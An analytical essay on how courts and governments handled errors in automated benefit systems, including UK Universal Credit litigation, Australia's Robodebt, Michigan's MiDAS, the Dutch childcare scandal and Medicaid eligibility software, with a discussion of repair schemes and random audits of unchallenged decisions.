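English judges reviewing benefit rules usually leave ministers to weigh the competing considerations. They ask whether the result was irrational, meaning outside the range of decisions a reasonable minister could make. Claimants rarely prove irrationality, but four working mothers did in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruling on Universal Credit's monthly calculation.

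Universal Credit counts the earnings a person receives in each monthly assessment period, and the first period starts on the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In 2018 she was paid on 28 February and then on 29 March, because the last two days of March were Good Friday and a Saturday. Both salaries fell into one period, and the next period had none.

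This made her benefit fluctuate, and she also permanently lost money. Parents could earn a set amount each month, then £192 for someone in Johnson's position, before their benefit fell by 63p for each further pound. When two salaries fell in one month, only one allowance applied to them, and the allowance for the month with no salary went unused. She lost about £121 each time this happened. It happened four times in 2018, for a total of £484, close to her own estimate of £500. Another of the women, Claire Woods, received £1,281 for one period and £65 for another. She turned down a promotion because two of the higher salaries in one period would have left her with no benefit.

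The Department for Work and Pensions accepted that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it, but argued that a solution would be expensive and would interfere with automation. One official said the computer system had cost £1.3 billion so far and needed about another £1 billion, and that enabling it to change assessment periods would add many hundreds of millions. A second official estimated that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, and the correction would last only as long as the claimant kept the same job and payday.

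The problem may have affected 85,000 people, though nobody had a firm number. At that number, the cheapest rebuild would have cost about £86 per person, less than Johnson lost each time two of her paydays fell in the same assessment period. The true cost could have been much higher, but the department's range of estimates was so wide that the judges had little reason to defer to it.

In the first part of the case, the Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's view that the regulations already allowed officials to move a salary into the right month. It did so because officials would then have had to work out which period many kinds of payment belonged to, and the rules were written so that a computer could do the calculation.

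The department lost on rationality. Lady Justice Rose could not accept that programmers were unable to make the software recognise when a payday fell close to the end of an assessment period, since weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead. She wrote that the department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Officials had told a minister in 2012 that the system might be able to pick out unusual changes in earnings. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

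The court left the choice of solution to the department, and in November 2020 the government changed the regulations so that it could move a monthly salary into another assessment period. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside four decisions about another claimant's benefit. Two of them predated the Court of Appeal's judgment, so the department had to recalculate those periods as well.

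### Pantellerisco's four-weekly pay

Sharon Pantellerisco looked after her grandmother, who had dementia, as an employee of a carers' centre. She worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. The benefit cap limited her benefits to £1,666.67 a month. The cap did not apply to claimants who received at least 16 hours' pay a week at the minimum wage, or about £569 a month. Four weeks' pay came to £525, so she fell £44 short in 11 months out of 12, although she worked exactly the hours on which the threshold was based. In each of those months, the cap cost her about £490.

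According to CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly*, she won in the High Court in July 2020, ten months after the charity that represented her started the case. The judge relied on *Johnson*, which the Court of Appeal had decided a month earlier, and on evidence that employers already reported how often they paid people. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021).

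The department's evidence was much thinner than in *Johnson*, and the judgment mentions no estimate of what a solution would cost. A civil servant, Carol Krahé, explained that the whole benefit was based on the calendar month and that the department wanted to use money people had already received rather than predict what they would receive later. She accepted that employers' returns showed how often they paid someone, but said the benefit calculation did not use this information. Knowing the pay cycle would not settle how to treat people with several jobs or changing hours. The Court of Appeal noted that the department had not developed these concerns in detail, but found them enough to show a real risk to the system.

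In both cases, the judges were more concerned with how far a solution would depart from the rules than with the size of the loss. Pantellerisco lost about £5,390 a year, 11 times as much as Johnson. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, the pattern the system was designed for, and the regulations were clearly meant to give her the allowance she lost. Moving the date of her salary by a day or two would only undo an accident of the banking calendar. Pantellerisco needed the department to count wages she had earned but not yet received, which conflicted with a principle that ministers had deliberately chosen and Parliament had approved.

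She also had no detailed solution. When the judges asked for one, her barrister suggested a threshold based on hours worked, which ministers had deliberately abandoned. CPAG had earlier proposed averaging people's earnings, as the department already did by hand for another purpose, but her lawyers did not pursue this in court.

That may have been a missed opportunity. Multiplying her four weeks' pay by 13 and dividing by 12 gives £569, which is exactly the threshold. The figures match because the regulations convert weekly pay to a monthly amount in the same way. For someone with one steady job, this is hardly more complicated than predicting bank holidays. The method would have worked less well for people with irregular earnings, and the judges might still have left the choice to ministers. But a worked proposal would have made it harder for the department to rely on general concerns.

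Pantellerisco eventually escaped the cap by finding a job that paid monthly. The Court of Appeal thought other claimants might do the same or work slightly longer hours, though it accepted that many could not. In *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, the Upper Tribunal waited for the ruling, then set aside a lower tribunal's decision and dismissed another claimant's appeal.

### When an authority corrects its own mistake

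An authority may also want to correct a mistake that helped a resident. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a case in *Moskal v. Poland* (2009), although officials rather than software had made the decision. Maria Moskal had worked for 31 years when she applied for an early-retirement pension for parents of seriously ill children. Her seven-year-old son had asthma. The social security board granted the pension in August 2001, and she resigned two days later because the board would not pay her until she did.

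Ten months later the board looked at the boy's medical records again, decided that he was not ill enough and stopped the pension almost at once. It did not ask her to repay anything. But she had no other income, and the authorities took until October 2005 to grant her a different benefit, worth about half as much. They backdated it but paid no interest.

The European Court accepted that authorities may generally correct their mistakes, even careless ones. Otherwise people would keep money they were never entitled to, which would be unfair to those who had been refused it. But the correction must not place an excessive burden on the individual, and judges should assess that burden differently when the authority alone caused the mistake. Moskal had acted in good faith, given up her job because of the decision and lost her whole income almost immediately. The Court held that Poland had violated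 her right to property.

The judgment is most useful to someone who relied on an automated award that later turned out to be too high because of a fault in the authority's software. The authority may be able to reduce future payments, but it has a weaker case for doing so overnight or for leaving the person without income while it works out what else they can claim. The judgment doesn't make the state pay for all its errors, and it doesn't directly answer an argument based on cost, because Poland did not argue that it needed to save money.

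### When a plea of cost succeeds

Authorities have won on cost when they already offered a fair chance to respond, as in *Mathews*, or when a correction would have interfered with a policy they had deliberately chosen, as in *Pantellerisco*. It also helped them if the person had other income or could avoid the loss. The cost argument failed in *Johnson* because the harm was predictable and served no policy, the claimants could not avoid it, and a narrow change would have removed most of it.

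Precise cost figures mattered little in these cases. The Supreme Court did not settle on an estimate in *Mathews*, and the department won *Pantellerisco* without estimating the cost of a solution but lost *Johnson* despite giving several estimates. A resident who challenges an automated rule in England will therefore probably do better by proposing a small, specific change that fits the rest of the system than by proving a large loss.

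## Repairing an error for everyone it affected

The four mothers in *Johnson* won a change to the rule, so claimants who had never gone to court benefited too. But most people who challenge an automated decision get a ruling on that decision alone, and the system goes on making the same mistake in other cases.

### Why one successful challenge changes one decision

If Ruth Dobbs wins her appeal, the tribunal can find that she never had a second job and restore her money, but it cannot order the welfare department to search for other claimants with mistyped insurance numbers. Its decision also does not bind later tribunals. The officials who carry out the ruling may never speak to the people who maintain the software. If the department concedes before the hearing, the tribunal makes no ruling.

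This arrangement made more sense when clerks decided cases by hand, because a clerk's mistake usually affected one case. Ng and colleagues point out that automation in tax and social security works across a whole system, so a design fault can violate many people's rights. They want public law to address such faults as well as individual rights.

Whenever an authority loses an appeal, someone there has to work out what kind of error caused the loss. A mistyped digit may affect only one person, but a wrong formula affects everyone to whom the software applies it. In Australia, officials kept using a formula despite years of tribunal rulings against it.

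### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the Department of Human Services each fortnight with the annual pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual pay evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

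Suppose Ruth lives in Australia. She is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives A$600 in benefit each fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing for the other 13. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

Her employer reports annual pay of A$26,000, which the software divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. It now treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no job:

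**False debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850**

With the scheme's 10% penalty she would owe A$6,435, although she reported everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes averaging income over the whole year, as in this example. According to Royal Commission findings excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department often used the employment dates given by the employer instead. Correct dates would have protected Ruth, but not a casual worker who was on an employer's books all year and worked only in some months. Such workers were common. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes government data in which almost nobody with earnings had completely stable pay.

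The department had good reason to expect problems. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In a pilot the following year, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so the department would use averaging in their cases. Those who did respond might need payslips from up to five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep.

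### How the department lost cases and kept the formula

People began winning cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2016. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that an average was not enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and the Royal Commission treated this as an admission that the ruling was correct.

An appeal would have been risky for the department because the tribunal's second-level decisions were public, unlike those at its first level. By accepting each defeat, the department could cancel one person's debt and continue to average everyone else's pay. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging and 114 in which it accepted it. The government minister Bill Shorten gave a slightly lower figure of 424 rejections in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

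Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read the March 2017 decision. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She described the workload fairly, but it is a poor excuse, because her own staff had picked out the important decisions on averaging and she sent summaries of them to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017. The lawyer received the summary of Carney's ruling but had no system for acting on the legal issues such rulings raised.

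The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which could look beyond individual cases, opened an investigation in early 2017. But the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, first withheld a 2014 legal opinion that cast doubt on averaging, then handed it over with a false explanation. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers cited this finding against critics for the next two years.

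Two lawsuits in 2019 forced the department to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion on averaging. It received his opinion against the practice on 24 September, told its minister five weeks later, and stopped raising debts solely from averages on 19 November, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish them. Publication would probably help more, because claimants' lawyers could then cite one person's win in later cases even if officials ignored it.

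### What the savings forecasts did

The government approved the scheme to save money. The legal magazine LSJ reports a forecast of more than A$1 billion from over 850,000 mismatches between pay records and reported earnings over three years. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the Royal Commission thought those had probably already yielded most of the money people really owed. The forecast assumed that the remaining mismatches would also produce debts, although a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment.

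The forecast also made averaging hard to give up. Staff could not investigate hundreds of thousands of cases by hand at a reasonable cost, so the savings depended on software that could calculate debts without further evidence. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, knew the proposal put to ministers was misleading and stayed silent, knowing the government could not achieve the savings without averaging. The anti-corruption commission later examined her conduct against a different legal test and found it was not corrupt.

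Once the scheme was running, managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and false debts increased both. Reports to the minister in 2016 described record savings but left out staff warnings that the debts were wrong.

Robodebt provides much stronger evidence about targets than the child benefit case, in which HMRC's savings forecast may have added to the pressure to expand quickly. The Royal Commission traced the pressure in Robodebt through emails, briefings and testimony. But the forecasts don't explain everything. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Officials under the same pressure could have passed on the legal advice honestly, and ministers would then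 have had to change the law or drop the scheme.

The scheme never produced the expected savings. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Refunds in 2020 and compensation in 2026

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion. The agency knew which debts were based on averaging and what people had paid, so people did not have to prove that they didn't owe the money.

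A refund doesn't compensate people for the years they went without the money. In November 2020, on the day a class action was due to go to trial, the government also agreed to pay A$112 million, which covered interest and the claimants' legal costs. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the court approved the settlement in June 2021. People received their shares in 2022.

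The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement they had negotiated. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, as Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) lists a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Judge Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the original settlement, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

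This time people had to register for compensation, and anyone who did not do so by 6 March 2026 lost the right to it. About 125,000 people registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each, though individual payments will vary. Only about a third as many people registered as had received refunds in 2020. The two groups are not identical, and some people may have decided that they had suffered no further harm, but many eligible people probably missed out.

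### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that issued accusations of fraud as well as debt claims like Robodebt's. MiDAS searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It could spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had earned nothing while claiming benefits could appear to have been working.

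The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. Claimants had about ten days to answer. If they didn't, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an official looking at the file. The agency demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

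Grant Bauserman's case shows how fast the agency could correct a single decision. The agency claimed almost $20,000 from him and seized his tax refunds in June 2015. He sued in September, and the agency withdrew its finding later that month. It had stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone in August, but tens of thousands of earlier ones still stood.

The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The work started under political pressure, and a settlement with the United Auto Workers union and several claimants in early 2017 committed the agency to finishing it. By August 2017 the review had produced these results:

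| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong | Approximate wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An earlier figure of 93%, which still circulates, comes from a first batch of about 22,000 automated findings. The table suggests that human involvement helped but doesn't prove it, because officials may have handled different kinds of cases. When an official was involved, a person accused of fraud still had a 44% chance of being innocent, which suggests that human involvement didn't help nearly enough. These are false discovery rates for the whole group, including people who never appealed. Very few authorities have produced such figures.

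The agency refunded about $21 million, and people did not need to apply for the review. Those seeking compensation for bankruptcies, ruined credit or lost homes had to go to court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants continue their suit against agency officials for taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. It held that the right to both was already clearly established, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. The court did not decide what each official had done.

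Bauserman's own case, in the state courts, took longer to reach the question of compensation. The state argued first that most claimants had sued too late, and then that nobody could claim damages from it for breaching the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the second argument by four votes to three in July 2022. The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. The settlement covered a few thousand people whose money the agency had seized, out of the 44,000 it had wrongly accused.

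### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefit, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. Software, law and officials each caused a different kind of harm, so the common description of the case as an algorithm scandal is only partly right.

From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model made some parents much more likely to face an investigation, but it did not determine how much they had to repay.

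The tax office read the law as requiring all-or-nothing repayment. Suppose a parent received €12,000 towards childcare and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove payments of only €800. The tax office would reclaim the whole €12,000, not just the part that corresponded to the missing €200. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law had always allowed proportionate repayment.

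Officials investigating childminding agencies made things worse by stopping payments to all the parents who used a suspect agency before finding out what each parent had done. They used an internal rule of thumb that 80% of such a group were fraudsters. The tax office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but any parent who was €200 short could still have lost €12,000. Interpreting the law proportionately would have limited these losses even if the model had stayed biased.

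The tax office had an early chance to repair the damage in March 2017, when the Council of State ruled for a parent whose payments the office had stopped during one of the group investigations. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax office, advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents in that group, but they did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that August. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice.

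By then ministers had promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wronged. Parents had to apply by the end of 2023. Officials first quickly checked whether a parent qualified for the €30,000. A caseworker then made a full assessment, reconstructing what had happened in each year, after which parents whose losses were higher could claim further damages.

The plan assumed about 26,000 affected parents. Around 69,000 people applied, and by 2025 the programme had accepted a little over 40,000 of them. Its expected cost rose from roughly €500 million in 2020 to well over €7 billion by 2024. The law gave officials six months for a full assessment, extendable by another six, but many parents waited two years or more. Thousands went to court just to get a decision. In 2025 the government aimed to finish by the end of 2027, with thousands of objections and damage claims still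 open.

The €30,000 payment was meant to be quick and generous, and for many families it was. But it gave everyone with a plausible case a strong reason to apply, and the first check determined whether they received €30,000 or nothing. A parent who had lost a few hundred euros could receive far more than that, while one who had lost a house still faced years of assessment. The tax office's records were incomplete, so caseworkers had to rebuild old files while they were supposed to be clearing new applications.

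### Medicaid systems and the queue for repairs

An authority that wants to correct its software may have to negotiate with a contractor first. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, depends on software that checks who is eligible. States run the programme, and at least 25 have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or operate these systems.

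DiJuana Davis and her children lost their Medicaid coverage in 2019, the year Tennessee switched to a Deloitte-built system, Pradhan and Liss report in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*. The state had wrongly merged her family's record with another family's while transferring the data, and a state official also blamed a worker's typing error from 2017. Davis got her coverage back, but before she could rebook the surgeries she had missed, she became pregnant and developed a dangerous complication. Even if a state pays old medical bills after correcting an error, it cannot go back and provide the treatment people missed.

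Davis and others brought a class action in 2020. They wanted Tennessee to restore coverage to everyone who had wrongly lost it. In August 2024, more than four years after they sued, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. He also found that the state knew its system was flawed. He wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. The state was still considering its next steps when the ruling was reported.

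To change the software, a state usually sends the contractor a change request. The contractor estimates the hours, and the two sides agree on the work and its price. Contracts cap the hours or the number of updates a year, so one correction may have to wait for another. When Florida wanted clearer letters for people losing Medicaid, Deloitte estimated that the change would take 28,000 hours, but the state's contract set aside 12,600 a year for all changes. Deloitte then offered a smaller version that would take 12,000 hours.

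In Kentucky, Beverly Likens lost her coverage in June 2023, partly because a fault blocked her new online application. A lawyer quickly got her coverage restored. Kentucky did not correct the fault until April 2024, and the full change took more than 3,500 hours and cost $522,455. The state's cheapest response to the next person with a lawyer would still have been to restore that person's coverage by hand.

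The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them. Deloitte says it corrects its own defects without charge and that change requests are for other work, such as a new policy. But what counts as a defect can be disputed. In Florida, which had extended coverage for new mothers from two months to 12, a state employee testified that the system had gone back to two. Deloitte's witness said that this was not a defect, but that the company had corrected it free of charge.

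Stopping an error and repairing its past effects can also require separate work. In April 2022 Georgia identified a defect that made its system recover too much from people who had been overpaid food or cash assistance, taking some residents' entire benefit. The state corrected the software 22 months later, in February 2024, but this did not repair the cases already affected, possibly more than 25,000. Those required a further change request for a single automatic update.

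### Michigan again, in 2026

In July 2026, KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* described the case of Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis and takes eight medicines a day. She applied for Medicaid in August 2025 under a programme for disabled people who work. The state refused her in September because its system had not registered her disability and so used the wrong income formula. Medicaid should have counted only half of her earnings. She paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January.

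Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, says that her organisation hears of two or three similar refusals a month and that she could not get a meeting with officials to discuss the cause. The state and Deloitte both deny any systemic problem. A few calls a month don't prove one, since people whose cases are handled correctly don't call a disability lawyer, but the calls are also likely to represent only a small part of all similar refusals. Officials could find out whether the problem is systemic by checking a sample of refusals against the disability records they already hold.

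Michigan had already corrected a similar problem. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health services warned that the system was moving disabled people into a programme that covered only family planning. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and since January 2025 the system has had to check every other kind of coverage before placing someone in that programme. Officials denied there had been a problem until reporters showed them the lobbyist's email, and they still maintain that the change did not correct an error. The change prevents wrong approvals in future, but people already in the limited programme would need a separate review.

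In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the way an organisation used it. They identified six common responses: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting ways to complain, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making limited concessions or delaying. Michigan's answers about Medicaid resemble denying or playing down the harm. Australia repeatedly accepted individual defeats while it continued averaging, which is a good example of making limited concessions or delaying.

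The study cannot show how common these responses are, because the researchers chose well-documented and mostly prominent disputes. An authority that quietly corrected its software after the first complaint would rarely appear among them. The researchers' practical advice still seems sound. They suggest that campaigners treat the period after a victory as a separate stage and keep up the pressure until the organisation has made the change.

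### How the repairs compare

| Case | Error | First successful challenges | When the practice stopped | Who had to ask | What people received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software treated annual pay as if people had earned it evenly | 2016 | November 2019 | Nobody for refunds; claimants had to register for the later compensation | A$746 million in refunds from 2020, A$112 million in 2022, and A$475 million approved in 2026 |
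| Michigan unemployment | Software treated mismatches and unanswered questions as fraud | By 2015 | August 2015 for findings by software alone | Nobody for the review; claimants had to sue for damages | About $21 million in refunds by 2017, and a $20 million settlement with final approval in 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Biased selection, suspicion of whole groups, and full repayment for small faults | March 2017 | October 2019 for full repayment; 2020 for the risk model | Parents, by the end of 2023 | At least €30,000 for each accepted parent, mostly from 2021, with larger claims still open in 2025 |
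| Tennessee Medicaid | Faulty data transfer and design errors | Individual corrections before the 2024 judgment | Faults remained at the time of the judgment | Individuals, then a class action | Restored coverage in individual cases; no general repair at the time of the judgment |

In the first three cases, the practice continued for months or years after people started winning their challenges, and most of the compensation came even later. Michigan stopped its automated findings fairly quickly but took about eight and a half more years to complete the settlement. The cases are all notorious, so they are weak evidence of how authorities usually behave.

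### Automatic repair and repair by application

An authority can repair a widespread error by correcting every affected case automatically, as HMRC did for some of the families whose child benefit it had stopped. It can instead invite people to apply for a correction, or review all the files itself, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. Reviewing all the files means people don't have to apply, but it takes a lot of staff time.

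Automatic repair will sometimes benefit people who were not wronged. Some Australians whose debts were calculated from averaged income had probably been overpaid, and the government refunded them too. The refunds were legally correct because averaging had never proved what they owed. When repair requires an application, by contrast, people who were wronged but don't apply get nothing.

Suppose an authority raised 10,000 debts of £1,000 with a faulty method, and 70% of them were wrong. If it refunds everyone, £3 million goes to people who really owed it. If it invites applications, 40% of the wrongly charged people apply and officials judge every application correctly, it refunds £2.8 million and keeps £4.2 million to which it has no right. Automatic repair gets less money wrong whenever:

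**Share of debts that are wrong > 1 ÷ (2 − share of wrongly charged people who apply)**

If 40% of people apply, the threshold is 62.5%. By this measure, Michigan should have cancelled the findings its software made alone, since 85% of them were wrong, and reviewed only the rest, which had an error rate of 44%. Staff would have had about 40,000 fewer reviews to do. Nobody knew these error rates in advance, but a sample of a few hundred files would have given a good estimate.

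The formula treats a pound wrongly kept as equal to a pound wrongly refunded. If keeping money taken from someone who never owed it is twice as bad as refunding someone who did, the threshold falls to about 45%. Most people would probably accept some weighting of this kind, since the authority caused the error.

Automatic repair also needs records of who was affected and how much they lost. An authority has these for money it collected, but not for a lost home, a missed operation or depression that followed an accusation of fraud. It makes sense to refund money automatically and require applications only for the other losses. Australia did roughly this, but only after two rounds of litigation. The Dutch programme made parents apply even for the first payment, so families with simple losses waited in the same queue as those with complicated ones.

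### Reasons for caution

The public pays for repairs, which can cost a great deal. The Dutch programme could cost well over €7 billion, and many of its applicants did not qualify. Australia's Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and proposed higher welfare payments instead, SBS reported in 2023. Higher payments would have helped people in need without years of assessments, but victims who had since found work would have received nothing, and some of the money would have gone to people Robodebt never affected. One welfare group said at the time that compensation was still necessary.

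Authorities also have to check whom they are paying, because people move, change bank accounts and die, and a large refund programme attracts impostors. These risks are a good reason to confirm someone's identity and account details, but a much weaker reason to make people prove the error again when the authority's own records already show it.

Finality is a more serious concern. Most legal systems set short deadlines for challenging decisions, so that authorities can close their accounts and people can rely on what they have received. After ten years, records may be gone and officials may have left. If every new judgment reopened every old decision, authorities might also become more reluctant to admit errors.

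A deadline is fair only if people could have discovered the error in time. Someone with an averaged debt in 2016 could not have known that the government had legal advice against averaging, or that a tribunal was rejecting it in unpublished decisions. The lawyers who settled the class action in 2020 also did not know everything officials had known. If the court had treated that settlement as final, the government would have saved A$475 million because its officials had hidden the evidence for long enough.

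## Targets and safeguards that make correction count

An authority that wants its targets to reward correction first has to count its errors, including those nobody has complained about. Michigan's unemployment agency learned how many of its automated fraud findings were wrong only after reviewing about 40,000 of them, although it could have estimated the number years earlier by checking a random sample in 2014. Circuit breakers and checks made before payments stop can prevent some errors, but they don't measure how many still get through.

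Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, wrote in December 2025 that practices involving AI were so new that they were easier to imagine or propose than to observe. This seems too sweeping about lawsuits and appeals, given what happened in Idaho, Michigan and Australia. It is fairer about audits, targets and contracts, where the best evidence comes from decisions made by people or from programmes that count human and software errors together.

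### Auditing decisions that nobody challenged

Suppose an authority stops 60,000 benefits a year. Ten thousand people object, and 4,000 of them win. An auditor then picks 400 of the other 50,000 stoppages at random, investigates each as if the person had objected, and finds that 40 were wrong. The best estimate is that 10% of the unchallenged stoppages were wrong. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error is:

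**1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points**

The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, so roughly 3,500 to 6,500 people wrongly lost a benefit and did not object. If the 4,000 successful objections all corrected real errors, the authority wrongly stopped about 9,000 benefits, and objections corrected 44% of those errors. The false discovery rate would then be 15%.

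These figures cannot come from objections alone, because the people who object are not a random sample. In the audit, everyone who did not object had the same chance of being chosen.

The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so 400 files would give almost the same precision for five million stoppages. If one claimant in 20 belongs to a minority, the sample will contain only about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be around 13 points. An authority that wants to know whether its software treats the minority worse has to sample it separately. If each file takes five hours, 400 files take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time official works in a year.

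An authority can easily make such an audit meaningless by having someone merely reread the file, which in Ruth Dobbs's case would confirm the mistake.

The United States has audited refused unemployment claims in this way for well over a decade. The U.S. Department of Labor describes the method in its *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. Every state samples its refusals at random each week, covering at least 150 refusals a year for each of three kinds of reason. Investigators contact workers, employers and others for new evidence. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project, sets out the results for 2023.

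| Reason for refusal | Refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals the agency had already resolved | Audits without an interview with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings too low | 11.26% | 13.10% | 56.74% |
| How the job ended | 11.05% | 2.20% | 49.35% |
| Continuing conditions, such as looking for work | 12.94% | 10.45% | 43.20% |

Applying the rates in the first and last rows to the estimated number of refusals gives an estimate of nearly 590,000 wrong refusals in a year. Not all of the workers affected lost money. Some had not claimed for the weeks in question or were ineligible for another reason, which the audit does not cover. Others may have won an appeal after the audit. The missing interviews also matter because a worker may know something that no employer or official will mention.

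The figures for single states are less certain. California wrongly refused an estimated 36% of claims in the last category, but that figure is based on 128 cases and has a margin of error of about 8 points. The department groups its results by the reason for refusal, so they don't show whether software makes more of these mistakes than officials do.

Counting the errors has not obviously reduced them. The national error rates have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. An audit directly helps only the people in its sample, and sometimes not even them. Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the workers whom auditors found it had wrongly refused, probably because its rules made old decisions final.

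### When an authority marks its own work

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also checked a random sample of its decisions and for years reported that 91% to 95% were accurate. It mostly hears appeals about disability compensation. Its judges and lawyers decide the cases, so research on the Board applies to software only by analogy.

A team of full-time lawyers read a random 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, could treat the programme as an experiment, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016.

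The checks made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed against decisions or how often the independent court above the Board reversed or returned them. The estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

Their explanation is that the Board used the programme to produce its accuracy rate, the share of checked drafts in which the team recorded no error. Every error the lawyers recorded made that rate worse. Two of the researchers wrote a summary, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. It reports that the team found faulty reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed against decisions the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader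 and colleagues, concludes that the programme served to reassure Congress.

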